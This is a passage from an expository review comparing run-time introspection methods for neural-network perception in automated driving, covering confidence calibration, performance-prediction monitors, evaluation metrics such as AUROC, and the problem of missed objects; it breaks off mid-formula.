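# Comparing introspection approaches for automated driving: confidence scores, performance metrics and past experience

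## What introspection is and how a monitor is judged

An automated vehicle works in three stages. Sensors such as cameras, radar and LiDAR (which measures distance with laser pulses) collect raw data. The perception system turns that data into a description of the road users and surfaces around the vehicle. The control system uses the description to plan a path, then steers and brakes to follow it. Introspection means judging at run time, without knowing the right answer, whether the perception system is making an error. The monitor is the component that makes this judgement and raises the alarm. Researchers also call introspection run-time monitoring, self-assessment or integrity monitoring.

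Most perception systems rely on deep neural networks, which learn from labelled examples instead of following hand-written rules. The monitored network is usually the detector, which draws a box around each object, assigns it a class such as car or pedestrian, and attaches a confidence score. *Introspection of DNN-based Perception Functions in Automated Driving Systems*, a survey by Yatbaz, Dianati and Woodman (published online in 2023, in print in 2024), opens with two fatal crashes. In 2018 an Uber test vehicle failed to detect and track a pedestrian with a bicycle correctly, and killed the pedestrian. In the other crash, Tesla's Autopilot momentarily lost the lane markings, and the car's owner died. Conventional fault detection looks for broken parts, but a neural network can run as designed on working hardware and still be wrong because the scene does not resemble its training data.

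### Why perception errors can be silent

Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van and the detector draws no box. The control system can't tell from the list of boxes it receives whether the detector missed a person or the street was empty. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026), a study of missed objects in LiDAR data, calls this kind of failure silent because the planning software gets no sign that anything is absent, and the rest of the output may look good. A phantom object, by contrast, leaves a box that later checks can examine.

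*Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) explains how a weakness in a network can lead to a hazard, using a model from ISO 21448, a standard on the safety of vehicle systems in which no part has broken. The weakness has no effect until something in the scene triggers it. The network then gives a wrong output, which may or may not make the vehicle behave dangerously. In one example, the training data contained nothing like a particular sign that requires drivers to stop. The vehicle may drive on if the network overlooks the sign, but it still stops if the network mistakes the sign for another one that requires stopping. Introspection is an attempt to catch the wrong output before the vehicle acts on it.

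Testing before release is not enough on its own. Developers have a finite sample of data, while the variety of situations in the world is practically infinite. Abrecht and colleagues point out that a rare event with severe consequences can matter as much for safety as a frequent one. The world also changes after developers have collected their data. For example, many datasets contain no electric scooters, so a detector trained on those datasets would generally classify a scooter rider as a pedestrian.

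A vehicle on the road can only estimate how accurate its detector is, because measuring accuracy requires comparing the detector's output with ground truth. Ground truth is the correct answer, and it usually comes from people who label recorded data by hand. The standard score for detectors, mean average precision (mAP), depends on it. Evaluators compute the intersection over union (IoU) of a predicted box and a true one, which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover together. A prediction counts as correct if its IoU with a true box of the same class reaches a threshold, often 0.5. As evaluators lower the confidence cut-off, the detector finds more of the true objects but usually makes more false detections. The average precision for a class is the area under the resulting curve of precision against the share of true objects found, and mAP is the mean over all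 classes.

### What an alarm leads to

The response to an alarm depends on whether anyone is available to drive. At Level 3 of the standard scale of driving automation, the system drives under set conditions but a person must be ready to take over, so an alarm can trigger a handover. At Level 4, a driver may not be available, so the alarm triggers a minimum-risk manoeuvre, such as slowing down and stopping at the roadside.

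Both responses carry risks. In *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2025) warn that a handover can be hazardous when the situation demands a fast reaction, and that emergency braking may be unsafe on a highway. A false alarm can therefore trigger a dangerous response to a danger that does not exist. They add that most studies of monitors do not investigate what the vehicle should do after an alarm.

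In *LFA*, a study of monitors for camera-based detectors, Keser and Knoll (2026) read the EU AI Act and the standard ISO/PAS 8800 as explicitly calling for run-time monitoring in safety-critical AI. On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous vehicles, which take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). The vocabulary may change with them, since a draft amendment from May, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), replaces "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one table with a phrase about fallback to a mitigated risk condition.

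### What a monitor can observe

A monitor can use the raw sensor data, the activations (the numbers inside the detector's network as it processes an input), the detector's outputs, or a combination of these. Sensor data reveals fog, glare or a dirty lens before the detector has processed the frame. But a monitor that uses only sensor data does not observe the detector directly, and two detectors may perform very differently in the same fog.

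Activations carry information about how this particular network is handling this particular frame, but their quantity makes them hard to work with. The TRIM monitor reads 640 channels at three points in a LiDAR detector and reduces each channel to five statistics: the mean, the standard deviation, the maximum, and the 5th and 95th percentiles. That still leaves 3,200 numbers per frame. Researchers also have not agreed on which layers to read, and Ferreira and colleagues report that the best choice varies between datasets.

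Outputs are the easiest to obtain and are exactly what the control system uses. But they contain less detail, and when the detector misses an object, there may be no output for the monitor to inspect.

### How researchers decide what counts as an error

To train or test a monitor, researchers need frames for which they know whether the detector failed. They freeze a trained detector, run it on labelled recordings and compare its boxes with the true ones. Keser and Knoll match each prediction to the true box of the same class that it overlaps most, provided the IoU is at least 0.5. If any true object is left unmatched, they label the frame an error. They use images that the detector was not trained on, because a detector tends to make fewer mistakes on its training images, and these would give the monitor too few examples of the failures that occur in traffic.

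In the TRIM experiments, Yatbaz and colleagues match boxes by distance on the ground, up to 3 metres. They count only road users in a corridor extending 50 metres ahead and 5.5 metres to either side. Under this rule, 918 of their 6,019 test frames (15.25%) are errors. A wider corridor or a stricter distance limit would give a different figure, so error rates and monitor scores from different studies are rarely directly comparable. Neither labelling rule counts phantom objects as errors.

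Earlier studies often labelled a frame as an error when its mAP fell below a threshold. Keser and Knoll argue that averaging can hide a single missed object. For example, a detector might find every vehicle and nine of ten pedestrians in a frame, with no false detections. Average precision would be 1.0 for vehicles and 0.9 for pedestrians, giving an mAP of 0.95. The frame would pass almost any threshold even though the detector missed a person.

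Human labels have gaps too. Keser and Knoll show frames in which their monitor raised an alarm while the detector correctly found distant vehicles that the annotators had left out. They attribute such false alarms to incomplete annotation. But the detector had found these vehicles, so this explanation works only if the detector had also missed some other unlabelled object.

Researchers also disagree about what a monitor should detect. Many studies test whether it recognises out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs unlike the data on which the model was trained. Ferreira and colleagues argue that researchers should instead score monitors on whether they detect wrong predictions, since the model may handle an unfamiliar scene correctly and fail in a familiar one. Their argument is persuasive for driving, where a monitor needs to flag a missed cyclist whether or not the street looks unusual.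 A high score for spotting unfamiliar images is therefore weak evidence that a monitor will detect missed objects.

### Four families of introspection

Yatbaz and colleagues divide the methods in their survey into four families, according to how the monitor reaches its judgement.

Confidence-based introspection uses the model's certainty or uncertainty about an output and raises an alarm when certainty falls below a threshold. Much of the research on this approach aims to make the scores realistic, because a network can be wrong with high confidence. In performance-based introspection, designers train a second model to predict how well the detector scores on a chosen metric, or whether it has made an error.

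Past-experience introspection stores earlier outcomes or internal patterns and looks up those that resemble the present case. One version keeps a performance record, an estimate of how often perception has succeeded at a given place. Inconsistency-based introspection, the fourth family, checks for disagreement between sensors, algorithms or moments in time.

The survey ends its review with a comparison, paraphrased below. An adversarial attack, which appears in the first row, is a deliberate change to the input that makes a model fail.

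| Family | Advantages | Disadvantages |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | The model's scores are there to use; low cost unless the method relies on repeated sampling | Open to adversarial attacks; depends on how well the model can represent its own confidence |
| Performance | Flexible, since designers can focus on different aspects of the task | Depends on the chosen metric; higher computational cost than the others |
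| Inconsistency | Uses sources already on the vehicle with little overhead; robust to bias because it draws on several of them | Assumes enough fault-free recordings to reveal an inconsistency |
| Past experience | Efficient where the operating environment is limited; computationally less expensive | Limits the system to a known prior; needs an efficient way to query past experiences |

These entries are claims that still need testing. Yatbaz and colleagues drew them from the literature, without running the four families on the same data. They say that the field lacks a common benchmark and that few studies report the complexity of their models. Vulnerability to attack appears only in the confidence row, but this doesn't show that the other families are resistant. The entry on computational demand is hard to reconcile with another part of the survey, which describes monitors that store activation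 patterns, a past-experience method, as computationally complex. A "known prior" is the earlier data or experience that a monitor relies on, and a network trained on past failures has one too.

The comparison describes only the inconsistency family as robust to bias. It makes no claims about bias in confidence scores, performance prediction or past experience.

### Where the borders are disputed

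Other researchers classify monitors differently. In the four-family scheme, a network trained to predict a detector's mAP from its activations clearly belongs under performance-based introspection. *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (Rahman, Corke and Dayoub, 2021) has only three families and puts the same network under past experience, because it learned from earlier successes and failures. The classifications also differ for monitors that store activation patterns from training and compare new ones against them. Yatbaz and colleagues treat these as past experience, while Rahman and colleagues treat them as a check for inconsistency with the training data.

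Ferreira and colleagues classify monitors by their place in the system, separating those built into the perception model from external ones. They sort the external ones by whether they read inputs, internal layers, outputs or other sensors. They reserve the word "introspection" for one kind of input monitoring, which learns to predict failures. They include in it the location-based work of the roboticist Corina Gurău, which the four-family scheme counts as past experience. Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner (2025), in *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception*, also sort monitors by inputs, internal representations and outputs. They use "introspection" to mean examining a network's internal states mainly to understand or debug it, which they distinguish from monitoring for safety.

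Recent papers add other categories. Keser and Knoll separate "feature-based" monitors, which use activations, from those that predict a metric. The TRIM paper restates the four families, then discusses activation-based methods under a separate heading. But the monitors in both papers use a network trained on labelled failures to predict whether the detector has made an error, so they are performance-based under the definition above.

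Monitors can read the same input but assess it in different ways. In the TRIM experiments, the same 3,200 numbers feed a trained network, which outputs a probability of failure, and a lookup, which measures the distance to the 50 most similar error-free frames from training. The network is performance-based and the lookup relies on past experience, although both read activations. Rahman and colleagues still have a point, since both methods rest on earlier data. In practice, training condenses that experience into the network's weights, while the lookup keeps the individual cases. Readers therefore need to know whose classification is in use to interpret a reported success for "past experience".

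### Recall, false alarms and AUROC

In an invented test of 1,000 frames, the detector makes an error in 150. The monitor flags 120 of those frames and 255 of the 850 error-free ones.

Recall is the share of real errors that the monitor flags, here 120 out of 150, or 0.80. The false-alarm rate is the share of error-free frames that it wrongly flags, 255 out of 850, or 0.30. Precision is the share of alarms that are right. The monitor has raised 375 alarms and 120 of them are justified, so precision is only 32%. Good frames far outnumber bad ones, and a moderate false-alarm rate on the larger group swamps the correct alarms from the smaller one. With recall *r*, false-alarm rate *f* and a share *p* of error frames,

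precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

By this formula, if the detector improves while the monitor's recall and false-alarm rate stay the same, each alarm is less likely to be correct. For example, if engineers improve the detector until only 15 frames in 1,000 contain an error, the monitor's precision drops to about 4%.

Real monitors can do worse than the invented one. The best version of TRIM reaches 80% recall at a false-alarm rate of 0.502. On the same 1,000 frames, it would raise about 427 false alarms and have a precision of 22%. The TRIM test data has two labelled frames per second, so 1,000 frames last a little over eight minutes, and the monitor would raise almost one false alarm per second. No driver could accept handover requests that often. Yatbaz and colleagues therefore present TRIM as a supporting signal that needs little computation, not as a standalone safety mechanism.

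Designers can trade missed failures for false alarms, or the reverse, by moving the threshold at which the monitor raises an alarm. For TRIM, the false-alarm rate is 0.239 at 50% recall and 0.759 at 95%. Recall is uninformative without the false-alarm rate, because a monitor that flags every frame has perfect recall.

The usual summary of performance across all thresholds is AUROC, the area under the curve that plots recall against the false-alarm rate. It equals the probability that the monitor scores a random error frame higher than a random error-free one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. TRIM's best AUROC is 0.704, so it scores the error frame higher in about 70% of such pairs.

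A monitor with a higher AUROC can still miss more errors at the threshold its designers choose. With one detector on KITTI, a set of labelled street images, Keser and Knoll obtained an AUROC of 0.912 for their own monitor and 0.891 for a simpler one that uses only the last layer of the detector's feature-extracting network. At the thresholds they used, their monitor caught 79% of the error frames, while the simpler one caught 94%.

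All these scores count frames and give every error frame the same weight, so a missed pedestrian ten metres ahead counts as much as a missed parked car forty-five metres ahead. Ferreira and colleagues therefore call for testing the monitor inside the complete system, where tests can measure both how much safety it adds and how long it keeps the vehicle out of operation. They cite a study in which simulated driving exposed safety violations that offline tests had not found.

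## The case for confidence scores

The simplest monitor uses the confidence score that the detector already attaches to each bounding box. Designers only have to pick a threshold, and don't need to retrain the detector or read its activations. Each score also applies to a single object, so a vehicle can slow down for a low-confidence pedestrian detection in its path and ignore a low-confidence parked car on the far side of the road. An alarm about a whole frame doesn't allow this distinction.

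Yatbaz and colleagues describe three ways of making confidence scores more realistic: rescaling them, combining several models or several runs of one model, and training an extra component to estimate confidence.

### Being unsure when wrong

In 2013, Grimmett, Paul and colleagues asked in *Knowing When We Don't Know* whether a classifier is suitably unsure when it is wrong. They called this ability introspective capacity and believed they were the first in robotics to study it. Precision and recall don't measure it, because two classifiers can make the same mistakes even if only one of them gives the vehicle reason to doubt its output.

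In one example, five classifiers all labelled a small window of a street image as background, although it contained a traffic light. The two Gaussian process classifiers were very uncertain, while the two support vector machines and a boosted classifier were confident. A vehicle could respond to an uncertain answer by collecting more data or asking a person, but it would have no reason to do either if the wrong answer were confident.

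A support vector machine uses the single model that best fits its training data, whereas a Gaussian process classifier averages the predictions of all the models in its family, weighted by how well each fits. Those models agree near the training data and diverge far from it, so the averaged prediction becomes less confident for unfamiliar inputs. In tests on road signs and traffic lights, the Gaussian process classifiers had better introspective capacity than the others and classified about as well. Neural networks have since replaced all of these classifiers in most perception systems, but averaging over models is still used.

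### Softmax confidence and entropy

A neural network that classifies objects ends with one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits *z* into probabilities that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

Softmax confidence is the largest of the class probabilities that the softmax function computes from the logits. Suppose the logits for one box are 3 for cyclist, 1 for pedestrian and 0 for car. The probabilities are about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, so the confidence is 0.84. A second box has logits of 1, 0.8 and 0, which give probabilities of about 0.46, 0.37 and 0.17. A monitor that flags boxes with confidence below 0.5 would flag only the second box.

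Entropy takes all the probabilities into account. Grimmett and colleagues used a normalised version, which for *K* classes is

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log_K pᵢ.

Normalized entropy runs from 0, when one class has all the probability, to 1, when every class is equally likely. The first box scores 0.48 and the second 0.93. Entropy can also distinguish cases that have the same confidence. For example, probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 give an entropy of 0.63, while 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 give 0.95.

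Many detectors score each class separately with a sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), so the scores need not add up to 1. With either function, training tends to push the scores towards the extremes. Riedlinger, Maag and Gottschalk (2025) explain in *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* that the usual training loss is designed to get the class right and does not by itself produce realistic probabilities.

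### What calibration adds

A detector is well calibrated if about 70 of every 100 boxes with a confidence of 0.7 are correct. Designers can then set a threshold for reacting based on how harmful each kind of mistake is. Suppose ignoring a real object is 19 times as harmful as reacting to one that isn't there. If a box has probability *p* of being real, ignoring it has an expected harm of 19*p*, and reacting to it has an expected harm of 1 − *p*, so the vehicle should react whenever *p* is above 0.05. This calculation fails if boxes with a stated confidence of 0.05 are actually real 30% of the time. *Cost-Sensitive Uncertainty-Based Failure Recognition for Object Detection* (2024) builds this kind of unequal weighting into the thresholds for individual boxes, and works with any pretrained detector that outputs uncertainties for both class and location.

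The best-known correction is temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues proposed for neural networks in 2017. It divides every logit by one number, the temperature *T*, before applying softmax:

p = softmax(z / T).

Engineers choose the *T* that gives the highest probability to the correct answers in a labelled validation set. A temperature above 1 lowers the model's confidence. With *T* = 2, the confidence score for the first box drops from 0.84 to 0.63. The model still labels the box a cyclist because, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes, dividing all the logits by the same positive number never changes which is largest.

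Temperature scaling does little to help a monitor tell correct predictions from incorrect ones. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026), a study of networks that label individual pixels, points out that rescaling the scores doesn't change how pixels rank by uncertainty. With several classes the order can shift, but only slightly. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, measured how well softmax confidence separates correct from incorrect image classifications, and obtained an average AUROC of 0.876 both with and without temperature scaling. Calibration gives the threshold a meaning, but it barely helps a designer who only wants fewer missed alarms at the same false-alarm rate.

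### How well calibrated detectors are now

Researchers usually measure a detector's calibration with the detection expected calibration error (D-ECE). They sort the boxes into bins by confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with its precision, the share of its boxes that are correct:

D-ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) × |confidence_b − precision_b|,

where n_b is the number of boxes in bin *b* and *n* is the total. If the boxes in one bin average 0.9 confidence and only 70% are correct, that bin contributes 20 percentage points, weighted by its share of the boxes. *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* (2020), an early study of the problem, also let the correction depend on a box's position and size.

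Several groups then tried to build calibration into training. Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues (2024) argued in *On Calibration of Object Detectors* that these groups had compared their methods with weak alternatives. They tested two corrections that need little computation and don't change the trained detector. Platt scaling fits a scale *a* and a shift *b*, and turns a confidence *p* into σ(a·σ⁻¹(p) + b). Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases. On COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, the uncorrected detector had a D-ECE of 12.8 points. The best training-time method reached 8.7, Platt scaling 0.9 and isotonic regression 1.3.

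The correction has to be fitted on the right data. When Kuzucu and colleagues fitted isotonic regression on a different image collection, the error rose to 14.2 points, higher than with no correction. For street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset, they used a stricter measure that requires confidence to match a box's IoU with the true object. Isotonic regression cut that error from 20.3 to 9.0 in clear scenes and from 18.5 to 10.0 in simulated fog.

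Detectors are still not well calibrated after training. Huseljic, Herde and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors*, concluded that pretrained detectors typically don't estimate their uncertainty reliably. Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026), in *Query2Uncertainty*, found the same with two 3D detectors on nuScenes, a driving dataset. The detection expected calibration error (D-ECE) was 8.6 points for the camera detector and 15.5 for the LiDAR detector. A separate isotonic correction for each class reduced these errors to 3.0 and 1.9. When the researchers corrupted the sensor data with effects such as snow, the errors after correction rose to 7.4 and 7.1.

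To correct this, they compare the detector's internal description of an object with those of correctly detected training objects, and adjust the confidence when the match is poor. Under corruption, this reduced the error only slightly, to 7.2 and 6.9 points. The error fell more, from 5.1 to 3.6, when they calibrated the camera detector in Boston and tested it in Singapore.

Some detectors don't need correcting. In *Evidential Deep Learning for Multi-Modal Anti-UAV Detection* (2026), a study of drone detection, temperature scaling slightly raised the error of an already well-calibrated detector, from 0.051 to 0.058. The scaling also cut the number of boxes above a fixed minimum score from 102,801 to 41,000. Engineers who recalibrate a detector therefore also need to reset every later threshold, or the tracking software will receive a different set of objects.

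### Asking the model more than once

A single score doesn't show why a prediction is uncertain. The image may be ambiguous, or the model may have had too little training on images of that kind. Two methods are meant to separate these causes by comparing several predictions. Monte Carlo dropout, which Gal and Ghahramani introduced in 2016, builds on dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of the network. Dropout stays on at run time, so repeated passes over the same image give different predictions. Deep ensembles, which Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell proposed in 2017, are sets of networks trained from different random starting points. Like Gaussian process classifiers, both methods average over several models that fit the training data.

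With *M* predictions, the average and the disagreement are

p̄ = (1/M) Σₘ pₘ and disagreement = H(p̄) − (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ).

Suppose two passes each give a 0.5 probability that a shape is a pedestrian. For another shape, they give 0.9 and 0.1. The average is 0.5 in both cases, so its entropy is 1, the maximum. But the disagreement is 0 for the first shape, which suggests an ambiguous image, and 0.53 for the second, which suggests a gap in what the model has learned.

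Detection makes this harder because each pass produces its own set of boxes, and software has to work out which ones refer to the same object. Beemelmanns and colleagues used six passes for dropout and six networks for the ensemble, and neither improved calibration. The camera detector's D-ECE rose from 8.6 points to 9.5 with dropout and 9.1 with the ensemble, and the ensemble also cut its mAP from 38.3% to 33.2%. They attribute these results to the grouping step, which merged neighbouring objects such as traffic cones. They also discard any box that appears in only one pass. This removes clutter, but such a box might be the only detection of a pedestrian that the other five passes missed. Repeated passes also multiply the computation for every frame.

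### Learning to estimate confidence

When a classifier makes a mistake, its softmax confidence is the probability it gave to the wrong class. ConfidNet, which Corbière and colleagues published in 2019, estimates a more useful number, the true class probability:

TCP = p_y, where *y* is the correct class.

If the "cyclist" in the first box is really a pedestrian, the softmax confidence is 0.84 but the true class probability is only 0.11. A true class probability above 0.5 guarantees that the classification is right, and one below 1/*K* guarantees that it is wrong. The correct class isn't available on the road, so ConfidNet adds a small network that predicts the true class probability from the main network's last internal features. This network is trained on labelled examples to minimise the squared difference between the predicted and actual true class probability.

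MetaDetect, published in 2020 by Schubert, Kahl and Rottmann, applies a similar idea to boxes. It leaves the detector unchanged and summarises its output for each box in a set of hand-designed measurements. One small model uses them to predict the box's IoU with the true object, and another predicts whether the IoU reaches 0.5. A low predicted IoU means the box is probably a phantom or badly placed.

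Both methods learn from the main model's past results on labelled data, so they are close to performance-based introspection. They are still confidence methods because they estimate confidence for each individual output. This also limits them in traffic, since MetaDetect can only score boxes the detector has predicted and cannot flag objects the detector missed.

### How hard softmax is to beat

These refinements would be worth the extra work if they caught more errors. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) tested whether they do in image classification. Researchers had been evaluating calibration, the detection of unfamiliar inputs and the detection of wrong predictions as separate problems. The study compared methods from all three areas, including Monte Carlo dropout and ConfidNet, on one benchmark that covered ordinary mistakes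 as well as failures due to corrupted images, new variants of known classes and entirely new classes. No method beat plain softmax confidence across all these sources of failure, though some did better on entirely new classes.

A separate benchmark, *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022), also found that none of the advanced scores consistently beat softmax. Methods that were better calibrated or better at spotting unfamiliar inputs were not reliably better at catching misclassifications. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) criticised commonly used metrics and re-ranked the methods on Jaeger and colleagues' benchmark, so the exact order of the methods is less settled than the strength of the softmax baseline.

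Recent work mostly supports softmax confidence as a baseline. In October 2026, Kalita and Singh tested whether a prediction that survives small changes to the image, such as a slight rotation or blur, is more likely to be right. On unaltered images, their consistency score had an average AUROC of 0.819 with standard convolutional networks, against 0.876 for softmax confidence, and took 8 to 15 times as long to compute. Consistency did add information under some kinds of image noise and when an attacker had manipulated the confidence. In one group of networks, averaging the confidence over flipped and shifted copies of an image raised the AUROC from 0.920 to 0.939.

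Ferreira and colleagues are less favourable to softmax-based monitors, which they say need little computation but seem to perform worse when the task is to detect actual errors. The two findings are compatible, because many of the monitors they describe alter the softmax score to spot unfamiliar inputs. One such alternative, the energy score, reached only 0.784 in Kalita and Singh's tests, so the plain softmax score is better at finding mistakes than some of its intended replacements.

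Softmax confidence is hard to beat, but it isn't sufficient. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) still calls it a strong baseline, with overconfidence as its main weakness. In Kalita and Singh's data, a typical run had about 600 images with a confidence of at least 0.9, and about 15 of those were misclassified. A monitor that flags only confidence below 0.9 would miss all 15. These results are also for image classification, where the model scores every image, whereas an object detector can miss an object and so provide no score for it.

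### When a missed object has no score

The main objection, according to Riedlinger and colleagues, is that a detector gives no probability that an area without boxes is free of obstacles. A monitor that reads only the scores of reported boxes may therefore register no error when the detector misses a pedestrian.

Good calibration doesn't reveal missed objects. Suppose a detector finds one pedestrian out of ten and reports it with a confidence of 1. Its D-ECE is zero, because the formula counts only reported boxes. *A Review of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors* (2022) criticised measures of this kind for ignoring what the network predicts about the background, and *Correctness Metric Matters* (2026) still lists ignoring missed objects as a drawback of the usual evaluation.

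Supporters of confidence scores can reply that a missed object often had a score, but the software deleted it. Detectors typically score many candidate boxes and discard those below a cut-off. The traffic light in Grimmett and colleagues' example was also missed, and its uncertainty was visible only because the classifiers scored every window, including those they classified as background. A monitor can recover some of this information by reading the low-scoring candidates, but most of them are false detections. *Probabilistic Object Detection* (2018) shows that the number of false detections rises dramatically when the cut-off drops from 0.5 to 0.05.

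A monitor can instead combine the candidates into one score for the frame. Ghobrial, Hond and colleagues (2023), in *A Trustworthiness Score to Evaluate DNN Predictions*, add up the areas of all the boxes below the cut-off:

suspiciousness = Σⱼ areaⱼ.

If the total exceeds a threshold, the monitor flags the frame as likely to contain a missed object. In a test on detecting people, this improved the precision of the alarms by about 5% over a rule that flags any frame with a low-scoring candidate. Area is a questionable weight for driving, though, because a distant pedestrian of 20 by 50 pixels adds only 1,000 to the total, while a doubtful shape of 200 by 300 pixels close to the camera adds 60,000.

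The sum of the confidences would be easier to interpret. If the scores were calibrated and no two candidates covered the same object, ten discarded candidates at 0.1 would include one real object on average. But engineers rarely calibrate scores that low. Kuzucu and colleagues, for instance, leave out low-scoring boxes when they fit their corrections, so that these don't dominate the result.

Riedlinger and colleagues replace the list of boxes with a map. Their network estimates an intensity λ at every point of the image, which describes how densely object centres are likely to occur there. The probability that a region *A* contains no object centre is

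P(A is empty) = exp(−∫_A λ).

If the intensity over the lane ahead adds up to 0.05, the probability that the lane is empty is 0.95. Networks that label each pixel can't simply be used the same way, because multiplying their probabilities treats the pixels as independent. A region of 1,000 pixels, each 99.9% likely to be road, would come out as only 37% likely to be clear.

On randomly placed Cityscapes regions of 1,000 pixels, the map had a calibration error of 0.003, against 0.225 for a pixel-labelling network of the same design. These figures cover only object centres, and a region without a centre may still contain the side of a lorry. When the test was whether a region overlapped any part of an object's box, the map's error was 0.084. Two standard detectors had an error of 0.99 when their outputs were converted into probabilities of empty space.

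The map's detection accuracy was lower, with an mAP between 49% and 55%, compared with 57% and 59% for the two standard detectors. To use it, designers must either replace their detector or run a second network beside it. Either choice gives up the main attraction of confidence scores, which is that the existing detector already produces them. Good calibration over random regions also doesn't prove that the map would single out the region where a detector has just missed someone.

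Earlier frames can also provide evidence of missed objects. *False Negative Reduction in Video Instance Segmentation using Uncertainty Estimates* (2021) uses objects found in previous frames to propose where a missing one should be, then filters the proposals using uncertainty estimates. This reduced the number of missed objects in street video. The method can't help with a pedestrian whom the network has never detected. If the network also scores that pedestrian's location close to zero, neither the low-scoring candidates nor their sum will show any sign of a person.

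## The case for predicting performance metrics

Performance-based introspection can warn of missed objects, which have no confidence score. Engineers run the detector on labelled recordings, note where it fails, and train a second model to recognise the conditions that go with failure. If the detector often misses people standing in front of dark hedges at dusk, the second model can learn to raise an alarm in such scenes, even when the detector detects nothing.

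The main argument for predicting performance metrics is that the monitor learns from the detector's actual errors. A confidence score, by contrast, is a by-product of training the detector to get boxes and classes right. Designers can also choose which errors the monitor predicts, such as missed pedestrians, badly placed boxes or any other failure they can measure on labelled data.

### From the image to the activations

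*Predicting Failures of Vision Systems* (Zhang et al., 2014) proposed a general framework in which a base system performs a visual task and an alert system warns when the base system is likely to fail. The alert system was a support vector machine that predicted failure from the image.

In *Introspective Perception*, Daftry, Zeng and colleagues (2016) tested this approach on a small drone flying through a forest. The drone estimated depth from a single forward-facing camera to choose among 78 short flight paths. For training data, the researchers recorded stereo depth at the same time and treated it as ground truth. The monitor's target for each image was the share of paths that the drone's perception system had correctly judged to be clear or blocked. Two networks extracted features, one from single frames and the other from the motion between frames, and a support vector machine used them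 to compute a failure score. When the score exceeded 0.5, the drone dropped its plan and moved for a few seconds without rotating, because rotation was known to cause bad depth estimates. With this monitor, the drone flew about 1,000 metres on average before a pilot had to intervene.

The researchers also compared the monitor with the depth system's own uncertainty, measured as the average variance of its depth estimates. The monitor was better at picking out images with large depth errors. The gap was widest for the least accurate of the three depth systems, whose uncertainty was only slightly better than chance. Daftry and colleagues suggest that a system's own uncertainty covers only some of the ways it can fail. They recommend combining the two signals where there is enough computing power for both.

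A monitor that uses only the image has to predict how the detector will respond, which varies between detectors. *Introspective False Negative Prediction for Black-Box Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) shows two detectors missing different objects in the same street images. Later monitors use the detector's activations instead.

A detector's activations can contain traces of an object it fails to report. In 2019, Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub noticed that some regions of a traffic-sign detector's internal maps responded strongly to signs it had missed. They built a monitor that looked for such regions where the detector had drawn no box. Yang and colleagues point out that not every missed object leaves such a trace.

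### Predicting a drop in mAP

The same three researchers then turned from single signs to whole frames. Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub (2020), in *Per-frame mAP Prediction for Continuous Performance Monitoring of Object Detection During Deployment*, trained a monitor to recognise frames on which the detector's mAP is low. It reads the last layer of the detector's backbone, which is the part of the network that extracts features from the image. This layer produces a stack of grids called channels, and each channel responds to a different visual pattern. The monitor reduces every channel to its mean, maximum and standard deviation:

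F = [mean₁ … mean_N, max₁ … max_N, std₁ … std_N].

A layer with 2,048 channels gives 6,144 numbers, three per channel. The mean shows how common a pattern is across the frame, while the maximum can reveal a strong response in one small spot, which averaging would dilute. The numbers don't show where in the frame the response occurred.

To make the labels, the researchers ran the trained detector on images it had not been trained on, and computed the mAP of each frame:

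label = failure if mAP < λ, otherwise success.

They set λ at a chosen percentile of these scores. If λ is the 20th percentile, the worst fifth of the frames count as failures. The label is therefore relative, so if engineers switch to a better detector and keep the percentile, a fifth of the frames still count as failures, although the detector may have handled many of them acceptably. A small network then learns to predict the label from the pooled activations. The monitor outputs only the probability that mAP is below λ, although the paper's title refers to predicting mAP.

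Rahman and colleagues tested the monitor on KITTI and on BDD, a more varied collection of driving video, using a detector with either a small or a larger backbone. When the training and test images came from the same dataset, the monitor's AUROC was 0.902 and 0.846 on KITTI and 0.820 and 0.795 on BDD. The average confidence of the detector's boxes had a much lower AUROC, at 0.320 and 0.358 on KITTI and 0.653 and 0.665 on BDD. At their alarm threshold, the monitor detected between 52% and 66% of the low-mAP frames.

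One of the simpler baselines, the number of confident boxes, deserves more attention than it received. The researchers tried it as a warning sign because they suspected that crowded scenes cause failures. On KITTI it had an AUROC of 0.128 with the small backbone and 0.110 with the larger one. Scores so far below 0.5 are informative, because reversing the sign of an indicator turns an AUROC of *a* into 1 − *a*. An alarm for frames with few boxes would have scored 0.872 and 0.890, which is close to the trained monitor in one case and better in the other. The count may be low because the detector missed several objects. The metric may also contribute to the result, since one mistake lowers mAP more when a frame contains few objects. On BDD the reversed count would have reached only about 0.63, well below the trained monitor.

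Rahman and colleagues also scored the detector and monitor together, using a measure that Zhang and colleagues had introduced. The system earns 1 point for a correct decision, loses half a point for a wrong one and gets nothing if it abstains. It earned more points with the monitor in every setting. However, these points imply a high tolerance for mistakes. If a decision has probability *p* of being correct, its expected score is

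p − 0.5(1 − p) = 1.5p − 0.5,

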